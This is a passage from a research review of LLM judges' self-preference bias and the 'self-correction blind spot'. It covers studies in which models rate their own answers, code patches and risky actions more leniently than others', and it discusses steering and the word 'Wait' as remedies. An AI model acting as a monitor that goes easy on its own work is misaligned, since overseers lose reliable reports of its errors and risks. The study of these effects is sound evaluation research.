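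If a judge favours its own text because it recognises it, it should favour only text that it identifies as its own. If familiarity is responsible, it should favour any text that it finds predictable, and treat its own and other models' text alike when their perplexity is equal. The two explanations are compatible, since a model may recognise its own writing by its low perplexity.

Rewriting the answers reduces self-preference but doesn't show whether that preference comes from self-recognition or familiarity. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in a more attractive style, and Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. The rewriting could have removed both the habits by which a judge recognises its own text and the phrasing that is familiar to it.

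Perplexity seems to have a limited influence on judges even when none of the text is their own. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between multiple-choice answers written in different languages. They measured each answer's perplexity by putting it in place of the judge's own reply to the question. For the judge they analysed most closely, the difference in perplexity between two answers correlated only weakly with the judge's preference, at about -0.3 to -0.4. When perplexity was equal, this judge still tended to prefer English answers to Chinese ones.

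### Text that a judge recognises

To show that a model missed an error, a study needs answers whose mistakes a program can verify. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge one another's outputs against lists of yes-or-no criteria. In one experiment, the criteria were simple instructions, such as using no commas. In another, they were tests that a computer program had to pass. A third experiment used medical conversations, whose criteria are more subjective, and took the majority verdict of five judges as the standard.

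The researchers looked only at criteria that an output had failed and measured how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. They divided a judge's error rate on its own outputs by its error rate on outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient toward both.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had by far the highest ratio on code, about 20. It judged that its own programs had passed 38% of the tests they had actually failed, compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models' programs. Part of this gap could be because a strong programmer makes subtler mistakes. But when the researchers grouped programs by how hard the 12 judges had found them to assess, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. On simple instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically reliable for only two.

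Pombal and colleagues also tested both explanations on the nine judges whose internal probabilities they could read. For each judge, they calculated the ratio for the quarter of texts with the lowest perplexity. Separately, they asked each judge whether it had written each text, then compared the judge's own texts that it recognised with those it did not.

| Texts compared | Simple instructions | Medical conversations | Code |
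|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the lowest perplexity | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
| Own texts that the judge recognised | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.88 |
| Own texts that the judge did not recognise | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

If familiarity were the whole explanation, the ratio should be close to 1 among texts that are all highly predictable. On code it was 1.48, so something else probably contributes. The other two tests provide little evidence on this, because most of these judges showed only slight self-preference there to begin with. The comparison is also rough, because a judge's own texts could still be more predictable than others within the same quarter.

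On code, judges were lenient with their own programs when they recognised them, but stricter with them than with other models' programs when they did not, and the difference was large. The researchers did not manipulate recognition, so it may not have caused the leniency. A judge may guess that it wrote a program because the program looks correct, and pass it for the same reason. GPT-5, the model with the ratio of 20, was not among the nine judges, so neither explanation has been tested on it.

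### Preference for a model's relatives

If familiarity matters, a judge should also favour models whose writing resembles its own. Awuni and colleagues tested this with the Llama, Qwen, Gemma (Google) and Yi (01.AI) model families. Models from the same family usually share much of their training. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, for 9,312 comparisons in all, but no judge assessed its own text.

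The obvious measure of a judge's bias is how much more often it chooses its own family's answers than other families' answers. By this measure, Qwen looked strongly biased, with an excess of 16 percentage points, and Yi looked almost unbiased. But the scores correlated closely (0.95) with the quality of each family's answers. Even a fair Qwen judge would have chosen Qwen's answers often because they were the best, while Yi's score understated its judge's bias because Yi's answers were weak.

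The researchers therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons when Qwen was the judge and 54.4% with the other three judges. Yi's won 49.7% when Yi was the judge and 42.1% with the others. The bias was 7.6 points for both models, 3.4 for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. Accounting for human verdicts on some of the answers did not reduce the effect.

Judges found answers from their own model family more predictable, with a perplexity of about 2, against about 4 for answers from other families. When the researchers added predictability to their statistical model, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61%. Among these tests, this is the best support for familiarity as the explanation for the bias, since no judge could correctly recognise text as its own. It does not show that familiarity caused 61% of the bias, because shared training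 could separately make a relative's answers easier to predict and closer to what the judge treats as good.

### Merit and guesswork

According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues argued in 2025 that stronger models prefer their own answers more, but largely because those answers are better. They used tasks with verifiable solutions, so they could isolate the cases in which the judge's own answer was worse. Pombal and colleagues report that judges in that study still tended to favour their own answers in those cases.

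A language model acting as a judge may choose its own worse answer over a better one without being biased toward its own text. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge that failed a question may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. They measured how likely a judge was to choose its own worse answer over a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's worse answer to the same question and measured again. Any preference for the worse answer in the second comparison cannot be a preference for the judge's own text.

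Across 16 models and 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the measured self-preference remained when the worse answer belonged to someone else, so only about 10% was specific to the judge's own answers. The examples below come from reruns of earlier experiments.

| Judge | Task | Chose its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | General requests | 49.8% | -0.2 points |
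| Llama-3.1-8B | General requests | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Multiple-choice exam | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | -22.8 points |

Guessing can look like bias, as it did with the smallest Qwen model. *Beyond the Surface* reported a self-preference of 41.7 points for this model on general requests, the highest of any Qwen model in that comparison. But the model chose the worse answer about half the time, whether that answer was its own or another model's, as it would if it were guessing at random. Subtracting an outside verdict does not remove this effect, because a judge that guesses picks its own answer half the time, however bad it is.

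The result for GPT-4 weakens the early evidence for recognition, which came from the same kind of news summaries. GPT-4 was less likely to choose the worse summary when that summary was its own than when it was another model's. But the rerun included only 104 such summaries, and another model judged which ones were worse.

Guesswork does not explain everything. On the multiple-choice exam, the excess grew with the size of the Qwen judge, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B model, although the largest judge had only 50 wrong answers to examine. Roytburg and colleagues attribute the 90% to uncertainty, but a judge could also be confidently mistaken, and reattribution would not help in either case. For example, a judge that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will prefer that answer whoever gives it.

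### Newer judges

Most of the models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Ansari and colleagues tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 620 questions that doctors had asked about patient care. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average. Telling the models who had written each answer reduced this gap by less than a tenth of a place.

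The table gives four of the judges, with average places worked out from the published results.

| Judge | Place it gave its own answers | Place the other judges gave them | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.3 |

Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99% of the competitors, but this does not by itself show extreme bias, because the other judges usually put the answer near the top too. Their high rankings also leave Opus 5 little room to rank it higher, since an answer that they place second on average can rise by only one place. The gap between its ranking and theirs may therefore understate how strongly Opus 5 favours itself.

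Guessing could produce a small gap like Qwen's, because random rankings pull a weak answer up towards the middle. It cannot explain Sol's gap, because Sol ranked its own answers near the top while the other judges placed them in the middle. Sol's ranking may still reflect a strength in its answers that the others missed. Ansari and colleagues had not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' own, so their study shows that judges disagree with one another about their own answers, but not which judges are right.

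### Familiar text and missed errors

A model judging answers can prefer its own without missing an error, for example if it chose its own version of the vinegar advice. Familiarity could still help hide errors, because a model's own mistakes usually consist of tokens to which it assigns fairly high probability, unlike many planted mistakes.

A test of familiarity would have to measure predictability at the error, because the perplexity of a whole answer may hardly change when one token is wrong. Suppose that a 200-token answer has a perplexity of 2, and changing one digit lowers the probability of that token from 0.5 to 0.001. If the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises only to about 2.06.

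Familiarity could also make a judge more lenient with both correct and incorrect work. Pombal and colleagues calculated their ratio only from criteria that an output had failed, so GPT-5's ratio does not show whether the model was worse at telling good from bad in its own code or just more inclined to approve it. Including criteria that the code had met would distinguish these explanations, as including sound arguments did in the experiments on healthy people.

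If a model corrects an error in the user's turn but misses the same error in its own turn, familiar wording cannot be the main reason, because the wording is identical in both, although the surrounding text may slightly change its perplexity. Familiarity is a more plausible explanation when a model accepts its own wrong answer with authorship hidden, since only the wording then indicates who wrote it.

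A patient with anosognosia who claims to have clapped has produced no clap to overrate, and patients with somatoparaphrenia even deny that the limb is theirs, so these patients are not showing a preference for their own familiar output. The motor-prediction account is a closer comparison, because in both cases an expectation hides a failure. But the patient's motionless arm contradicts the expectation, while a model's mistake often agrees with its own predictions, so there may be no contradiction to detect.

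## The same error in the user's turn and in the model's own turn

A model that fails to correct a mistake may lack the knowledge to do so, or may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025, revised 2026) separated these possibilities by placing the same wrong text in either the user's turn or the model's own turn. Fourteen models corrected most of the errors in the user's turn, but on average they lost 64.5% of that ability when the same errors were in their own turn. Tsui calls this loss the self-correction blind spot.

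### "1 + 1 = 3" in both positions

The easiest item in the benchmark asks for 1 + 1 and supplies the wrong answer, 3. In one version, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. The model in Tsui's example replied that the sum was 2 and suggested checking it with a calculator or counting blocks. In the other version, the user's message contains only the question, and the model's turn begins with the wrong answer, as if the model had written it. This time the model ended its turn without correcting the sum.

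If a model corrects a wrong answer to 1 + 1 in a user's message but not in its own turn, ignorance of the right answer cannot explain the failure. Marcel's patients gave similar evidence when they judged the examiner's ability to clap more accurately than their own.

Tsui tested the models on three sets of errors:

| Dataset | Items | Where the errors came from |
|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 ("Self-Correct Like I am 5") | 286 | Simple slips in trivial questions about numbers and letters |
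| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | Mistakes that GPT-4.1 planted in worked solutions to school word problems |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | Genuine mistakes by language models in harder mathematics |

One of the harder problems is to count the ways five Democrats, five Republicans and one independent can sit round a table with each party together. The supplied solution treats each party as sitting in its own circle and gets 7,200 instead of 28,800. The model being tested has to notice the error and find the right number.

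Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each reply reached the right final answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed with its judgments on 95% of a sample of 238 replies. A model that distrusted every answer would rarely be marked correct on the word problems, because it has to produce the right answer itself. It could be marked correct on 142 of the 286 trivial items, because those ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, and rejecting one number leaves the other.

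But all the supplied solutions are wrong, so the benchmark cannot show whether a remedy that makes a model correct more errors also makes it abandon more right answers, as some people did when they mistook their own sound arguments for a stranger's.

### How the blind spot is calculated

Tsui's formula compares a model's accuracy in the two positions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

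A version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that Tsui had trained further solved 55.6% of the school problems when the error was in the user's turn and 36.3% when it was in the model's own turn. Its blind spot score was 1 − 0.363 ÷ 0.556 = 0.347, meaning that its success rate was about 35% lower when the error was in its own turn. A score of 0 means that the error's position made no difference, a score of 1 means that the model never recovered from an error in its own turn, and a negative score means that it did better when the error was in its own turn.

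The ratio may not show how well a model corrects errors overall. Before the extra training, the same Llama model had similar blind spots on the school problems (0.971) and the harder problems (0.889). But when the error was moved from the user's turn to the model's own, its success rate fell by 63 percentage points on the school problems, from 65.2% to 1.9%, and by only 16 points on the harder ones, from 18.1% to 2.0%. A distilled reasoning model of the same size had a blind spot of only 0.005 on the harder problems, yet it failed about half of them whether the error was in the user's turn or its own.

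### What the models did

The table shows the average accuracy of the 14 models, none of which was a reasoning model or had its reasoning mode switched on. The last three rows show accuracy when Tsui added a single word after the error in the model's own turn.

| Position of the error | Trivial questions | School problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's turn | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
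| Model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's turn, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Model's turn, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Model's turn, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 98% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-32B recovered from about one of the 286. The blind spot also appeared outside mathematics, averaging 62.8% across four models on puzzles about logical order and tracking objects that people swap.

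The test requires writing the beginning of the model's reply, which most companies that sell access to closed models do not allow. Tsui could test two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, and found average blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%. Sonnet 4 did worst on the easiest material, correcting 99.7% of trivial errors in the user's turn but only 42.7% in its own. Both models are at least a year old, and their successors may score differently.

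### Training on polished answers

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples from which models learn to be assistants. The people who write and rate these examples prefer clean answers, so the assistant's turn rarely contains a mistake followed by its correction. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in several training datasets. In the five ordinary ones, the median example contained none. In two datasets that reasoning models had generated, the medians were 30 and 170.

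This would explain why a model stops after writing "1 + 1 = 3" without correcting it. Once the assistant's turn contains a complete answer, the most likely next token is the marker that ends the turn, because that marker usually followed such answers in training. When the wrong sum is in a user's message, the model writes a new reply, and in training such replies often corrected the user.

To test the explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that contained errors and corrections. The average blind spot fell by 76.0%.

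| Dataset | User's turn, before → after | Model's turn, before → after | Blind spot, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 79.7% → 67.8% | 13.6% → 61.9% | 0.829 → 0.088 |
| School problems | 65.2% → 55.6% | 1.9% → 36.3% | 0.971 → 0.347 |
| Harder problems | 18.1% → 29.5% | 2.0% → 23.2% | 0.889 → 0.212 |

More than 98% of the training examples were unrelated to mathematics, so the model probably acquired a habit of reconsidering rather than new mathematical knowledge. But on two of the datasets, training also made the model worse at correcting errors in the user's turn, which would shrink the blind spot even if self-correction didn't improve. If the model's accuracy on errors in the user's turn had stayed at 65.2% on the school problems, its blind spot would have been 44% instead of 35%.

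The result shows that correction examples can reduce the blind spot. It is weaker evidence that a lack of such examples caused the blind spot, just as a patient's response to cold water does not show what caused the denial.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, solved 88.9% of the school problems when the error was in the user's turn and 91.6% when it was in its own. For several of these models, the most common first word after an error in their own turn was "Wait".

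Users can switch reasoning on or off in Alibaba's Qwen3 models without changing the model. With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B recovered from an average of 4.5% of the errors in its own turn. With reasoning on, it recovered from 89.4%. The model had the same stored knowledge both times, so the difference must come from how it used that knowledge.

One exception was the 8B version of the DeepSeek model, which corrected 90.6% of the trivial errors in the user's turn and 46.2% in its own. Agents may also fail to repair their mistakes in longer tasks. *SecondChance* (2026) tested agents, including GPT-6.1 Sol, that had an error in their history. In one set of tasks, the agents corrected 9 of 455 runs without help, 14 when told where the error was, and 54 when given a plan for the repair. This shows that an agent may need more than a reason to check its earlier work, though the experiment does not measure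 a blind spot because it did not move the error between turns.

### How "Wait" reopens an answer

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, from 64.5% to about 7%. This required no training, and the word contains no information about the error. On the trivial questions, the models did slightly better with "Wait" than when the error was in the user's turn.

Part of the effect may arise because "Wait" replaces the marker that would have ended the turn, so the model has to keep writing. In pretraining text, "Wait" often comes before someone changes their mind, so the model becomes likely to re-examine its answer. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. All three words signal a change of direction, so testing a neutral word such as "So" would show how much of the benefit comes from merely continuing.

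Reasoning models produce the word "wait" unprompted, but a correction does not always follow. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found that the word sometimes reopens a problem and sometimes appears when the model is only rechecking a solution it has already reached. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) found that a model's internal activity just before the word helped predict it and shaped the reasoning that followed. In Tsui's test, the experimenter supplied the word, so the model did not need to reach the internal state that would produce it.

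### The conversational-role direction

Tsui also looked for the difference inside the model between an error in the user's turn and the same error in the model's own turn. At each layer, a model represents a token as a list of several thousand numbers, called the token's activation. Tsui recorded the activation at the last token of each error in both turns and subtracted the user-turn version from the model-turn version. The average of these differences over many errors is the conversational-role direction.

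If activations had only two numbers, and the same error produced (4, 1) in the model's turn and (1, 1) in the user's turn, the direction would be the difference, (3, 0). Subtracting it from the model-turn activation would give the user-turn activation, (1, 1).

In the steering test, Tsui left the transcript unchanged, with the error in the model's turn. Tsui subtracted the direction from the 13th-layer activation at that one token, at several strengths, and used a random direction of the same length as a control. The table gives accuracy on the school problems for two small models.

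| Strength of steering | Llama-3.1-8B, role direction | Llama-3.1-8B, random direction | Qwen2.5-7B, role direction | Qwen2.5-7B, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.9% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 1 | 3.4% | 1.8% | 25.6% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 27.2% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 25.8% | 1.9% | 31.4% | 19.1% |
| 5 | 31.4% | 2.8% | 60.8% | 19.2% |
| None, error in the user's turn | 65.2% | – | 89.5% | – |

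The role direction improved self-correction far more than the random direction did, so its effect did not come only from disturbing the model. A direction that Tsui calculated from the school problems also worked on the harder problems and, for Llama, on the trivial questions. Qwen had little blind spot to remove on the trivial questions.

Steering recovered only part of the lost ability. A strength of 1 shifts the activation by the full average difference between the two positions, yet it raised Llama's accuracy only from 1.9% to 3.4%. Stronger effects required shifting the activation several times further than the change of turn normally does. Steering one token in one layer does not stop the model from reading the marker that opens its own turn. The direction therefore influences self-correction but probably carries only some of the information about whose turn it is.

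Tsui found that "Wait" shifts the activation along this direction only slightly, on average by the equivalent of a steering strength of 0.09 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen. Even a strength of 1 did little, so these shifts cannot explain the large gains from "Wait", which must work mostly through another mechanism.

A related experiment suggests what this route might involve. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) took a direction from the activations of an ordinary Llama model and added it to the activations of a reasoning model built from Llama. The reasoning model began to backtrack, but the ordinary model did not when steered the same way. Training seems to have connected an existing internal signal to backtracking.

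### A mathematical theory that does not hold up

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, claim to have proved when the blind spot arises. They treat a mistake as a disturbance to the model's internal state, which a matrix, F, carries forward as the model writes. Whether the disturbance grows depends on F's spectral radius, ρ, the size of its largest eigenvalue. After ten applications of F, a disturbance grows about sixfold if ρ is 1.2 and shrinks to about a tenth if ρ is 0.8. They claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because its own mistakes then grow until its predictions support them. A user's mistake does not grow this way because it enters the conversation as fixed text.

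But in Tsui's experiment the mistake in the model's turn is fixed text too, because the experimenter inserts it in both turns. The theory therefore relies on a difference that is absent from the experiment it tries to explain. The theory also describes each token's internal state as the previous token's state plus a change. In the models Tsui tested, the state builds up this way from layer to layer, but each new token starts from its own representation and uses information from the earlier ones.

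The theory's account of "Wait" contains an algebraic error. The proof assumes that a word with strength κ changes the radius to ρ + κ(1 + ρ), and that correction requires the result to be below 1. This gives:

κ < (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

Petrova and Vejsiu then state the opposite, that κ must be above this threshold. They put the strength of "Wait" at 0.243 and test it at ρ = 0.95, where the threshold is 0.026. By their formula, the word would raise the radius from 0.95 to about 1.42 and so create a blind spot. Under their theory, there is also no blind spot at 0.95 for "Wait" to remove.

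The reported measurements do not make up for the flaws in the argument. Petrova and Vejsiu give an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models before any remedy, but the four separate scores, 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, average 35.7%. The 64.5% is identical to Tsui's average for 14 other models. They also say that their predictions match the measured rates to within 3.2%, but their theory predicts only whether a blind spot exists, not its size. The 3.2% describes how closely a line fitted afterwards matches the data. Their remaining finding is that reasoning models have smaller blind spots, which Tsui had already found.

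### Mistakes that the models made themselves

Tsui warns that the 64.5% figure results from the controlled design and is not an estimate of how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. Planted errors suit the experiment because most are easy to correct once a model looks at them, but a model's own errors often come from gaps in its knowledge.

Tsui therefore collected natural errors in mathematics and factual questions that three small models had made and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in the user's turn, the models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source. The blind-spot formula is useless here because selecting uncorrected errors guarantees a score of zero in the model's own turn. Some of the errors the models still missed must be beyond their knowledge, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

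Tsui treats the 4.3–10.8% as a lower limit on the errors that the models could have caught. But the figure may overstate the effect of moving the error from one turn to the other. Models that retry only the problems they failed will solve some of them whatever else changes, much as some patients recover from denial without treatment. The missing control is to have the models solve the same problems again without seeing the errors.

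Models may also react differently to planted text than to text they wrote. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B replies that it or other models had written, and measured how widely it spread its probabilities over the next token. It was more certain when it had written the reply itself and when the reply was in the assistant's turn, and each factor had an effect without the other. A planted error is in the assistant's turn but was not written by the model, so a genuine error might be harder to correct. G. and Lindsey did not test whether greater certainty makes a model correct less.

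### What moving the error also changes

In Tsui's design, moving the error into the user's turn changes who appears to have written it, but it also makes the model start a new reply instead of continuing one. In addition, a user who writes "The answer is 3" after a question seems to be asking for a check. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the role from the position in the conversation, and so uses the term "conversational role" instead of authorship.

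In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) left a wrong claim in the model's own working and asked the model to check that working. In other runs, they added an identical copy of the claim as a user's message, a calculator's output or a note in the system's memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each, and counted how often the model explicitly rejected the claim. The best placement of the copy raised the rejection rate significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations. Llama-3.3-70B rejected none of the wrong claims in its own arithmetic, but it rejected 60% when a copy appeared in a user's message and 87% when a copy appeared in memory.

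The copy also draws the model's attention to a particular claim, and a copy in the model's own turn might have had some of the same effect. Chen and colleagues found that, in one model, setting the copy apart with brackets or tags accounted for part of the gain. The models often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim, so the remedy led them to point out errors more often but did not improve their final answers. In Tsui's test, by contrast, the change of turn affected whether the model answered correctly.

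The user's turn can also make a model less critical. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models all the evidence they needed along with a wrong earlier answer. For one model, Nemotron, the wrong answer lowered accuracy by 16.1 points when worded as the assistant's confident view and by 32.9 points when a user insisted on it. The user's insistence may matter more than whose turn the error is in, but an error can still be hard to correct when it comes from someone else.

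### Steering compared with vestibular stimulation

Steering, like cold water in the ear, changes an internal state without adding evidence, so a correct answer after steering shows that the information was already available. Adding "Wait" is more like an examiner asking "Are you sure?", because it adds a word to the conversation but no evidence.

The direction of the intervention matters in both patients and models. Cold water in the wrong ear tends to make neglect worse, and when Tsui added the role direction instead of subtracting it, Llama's few corrections disappeared almost entirely. The model experiments are better controlled, because a researcher can repeat the same problem with a random push of equal size, while a patient can feel the water. On the trivial questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 13.6% to 48.6% at a strength of 3 but fell back to 27.3% at 5. At that strength, it sometimes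 wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if its own earlier words had come from a user.

Both interventions vary in their effects. The water helped patients for anywhere from seconds to days. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) cites studies in which steering varied between inputs and models and weakened over ten turns of conversation. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so once it stops, the model has the same blind spot when it makes its next error. But a correction the model wrote while steered stays in the transcript and can guide later answers. Mrs. M. had no such record and forgot her admission when the water's effect wore off.

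The two remedies differ most in their effect on ownership. When cold water worked on patients with somatoparaphrenia, they accepted as their own an arm they had attributed to someone else, and regained awareness as well. Steering moves a model's state towards the one it has when the words are someone else's, and the model corrected more errors when its own text looked less like its own.

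## Giving a model's work another author or a fresh session

A developer who wants a model to judge its own work more accurately can move an error from the model's turn to the user's turn, which changes its apparent author. The developer can also add a label such as "another model wrote this" or open a fresh session.

| Remedy | Stated author | Turn that contains the work | Earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
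| Label naming another author | Changes | Stays the same | Remains |
| Move into the user's turn | Stays the same | Changes | Remains |
| Fresh session | Stays the same | Changes | Disappears |

A fresh session always moves the work into a user's message, because somebody has to paste it there. If a fresh session helps, the reason could be the new position, the missing history, or both.

### Models that rate their own code

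In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches (changes to a program's code) for real bugs in open-source software. The bugs came from SWE-bench, a benchmark that supplies tests for each bug, and the researchers chose ones that a weaker model had failed to fix so that broken patches would be common. Each model then rated the correctness of its own patch on a ten-point scale, and the researchers used the tests to check whether the patch worked.

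The researchers compared three arrangements. In the baseline, a user's message in a new conversation contained the bug report and the patch, with no author named. In the same-turn version, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply. In the next-turn version, the patch was in the model's earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating.

To measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones, the researchers used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen broken one, with a tie counting as half. It is 1 if every working patch is rated above every broken one and about 0.5 if the model guesses. The invented ratings below are for three working and three broken patches.

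| Situation | Working patches | Broken patches | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 9, 8, 6 | 4, 3, 2 | 1 |
| Every rating rises by one point | 10, 9, 7 | 5, 4, 3 | 1 |
| Only the broken patches gain | 9, 8, 6 | 7, 4, 3 | 0.89 |

In the last row, one of the nine pairs is in the wrong order, because a broken patch is rated 7 and a working one is rated 6. Raising every rating equally leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a fall in the AUROC means the model has become worse at telling good work from bad, whereas a rise in its average rating might only mean it has become more generous.

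The AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.89 when the model rated its patch in the same turn, and 0.92 when it did so in the next turn. In 100 random pairs of a working and a broken patch, the model would rank the broken one higher in about one pair in the baseline, 11 in the same turn and eight in the next. Waiting for the next turn reversed less than a third of the drop in AUROC. As in the last row of the table, ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones. Models also tended to be more lenient when rating the risk of code or actions from their own turn, occasionally by a wide margin.

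### Which model the scores belong to

The paper is inconsistent about which model gave these ratings. The text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but the caption of the ratings figure describes GPT-5 rating its own patches, with Claude Sonnet 4 rating them for comparison.

The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 holds whether or not the caption is right, because both numbers describe a model judging its own work. The caption does matter for a second comparison, in which the judge reached 0.99 on patches that were not its own, even in the same-turn and next-turn versions. If the caption is right, Claude scored that 0.99 and GPT-5 scored the 0.89, and Claude may simply be the better judge of code.

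A baseline of 0.99 is also surprisingly high for a judge that cannot run the code. A reader of *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong, noticed that average baseline ratings barely differed between the models that wrote the patches, and that almost every judge seemed to rate GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano. Judges that separated working from broken patches almost perfectly should rate GPT-5's patches higher, unless GPT-5 fixed no more of these bugs than GPT-5-nano did. The 0.99 may therefore not hold for the other models in the study.

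### Why the model's own patches are different

The bias was strongest on-policy, when a model rated work it had generated itself. When the researchers placed another model's patch in the model's own earlier turn, the inflated rating mostly disappeared. This counts against the possibility that the baseline message merely sounded like a request for harsh criticism, since that would have lowered the ratings of other models' patches too. The bias was also weaker and less consistent on essays and exam questions the researchers supplied in advance.

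Testing a judge on a stored set of patches would therefore miss most of the problem. Suppose a developer finds that broken patches in such a set never score above 6, and so lets an agent merge any patch it rates 7 or higher. When the agent rates patches it has just written, some of the broken ones will score 7.

Khullar and colleagues suggest that models somehow recognise their own answers. But in *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) report that models are poor at identifying their own code. They had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, solve short Python problems, then showed each model one solution at a time and asked whether it had written it.

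Two thirds of the solutions came from other models, so a model that always denied writing the solution would have been right 66.7% of the time. Barkhordar and Thapa therefore averaged the share of its own solutions that a model claimed and the share of the others that it denied writing. Guessing gives 50% on this measure, and the models scored between 49% and 58%.

When the models had to pick their own solution from a pair, they mostly chose the longer one. Claude Haiku was right in 83.9% of its pairs with DeepSeek-V3, whose code was usually shorter. It was right in only 31.5% of its pairs with GPT-5, whose code was usually longer, and mistook GPT-5's solution for its own in the rest. When the researchers stripped out comments and renamed variables, 10 of the 12 results they tested again fell to about chance.

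A model in a fresh session therefore probably could not name the author of a patch if asked, but it might still treat its own code differently. That possibility fits G. and Lindsey's finding that a model's certainty rose both when it had written the text and when the text was in its turn. A model's own patch in its own turn meets both conditions, and a fresh session removes only the second.

### "Your own selection"

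Khullar and colleagues also tested authorship labels alone. They put insecure patches in a user's message and said that the judge had written them, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote them. Each model's average risk ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale across these conditions. The ratings changed much more when the patch appeared in the model's own turn.

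Chae and colleagues, in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that labels do matter. To prevent judges from recognising a writing style, they gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as characters, events and settings. Each model picked the 20 most useful for a single story and repeated the task 30 times. The models wrote no stories, so the judges assessed only the selections. These still differed by model, and a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

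In the first experiment, the judges rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, without knowing who made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average ratings than other models'. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same score, the judges' average preference for their own selections was 0.003 points. A second analysis that kept all ten judges also found no reliable preference.

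The second experiment used pairs of selections, one made by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had rated almost equally without knowing the source. The researchers labeled each selection as "your own selection" or as the choice of "another language model", and half of these labels were false. The table shows the average ratings.

| Who made the selection | Label: the judge's own | Label: another model's |
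|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the rating by 0.43 points, and the real source made almost no difference. All ten judges rated selections higher when these were labelled as the judge's own. Compared with the first experiment, six judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for work labelled as their own, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as another model's, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered both.

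### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies used different rating scales, so the label effects are easier to compare as fractions of each scale's range.

| Study and material | Scale | Difference between labels | Share of the scale |
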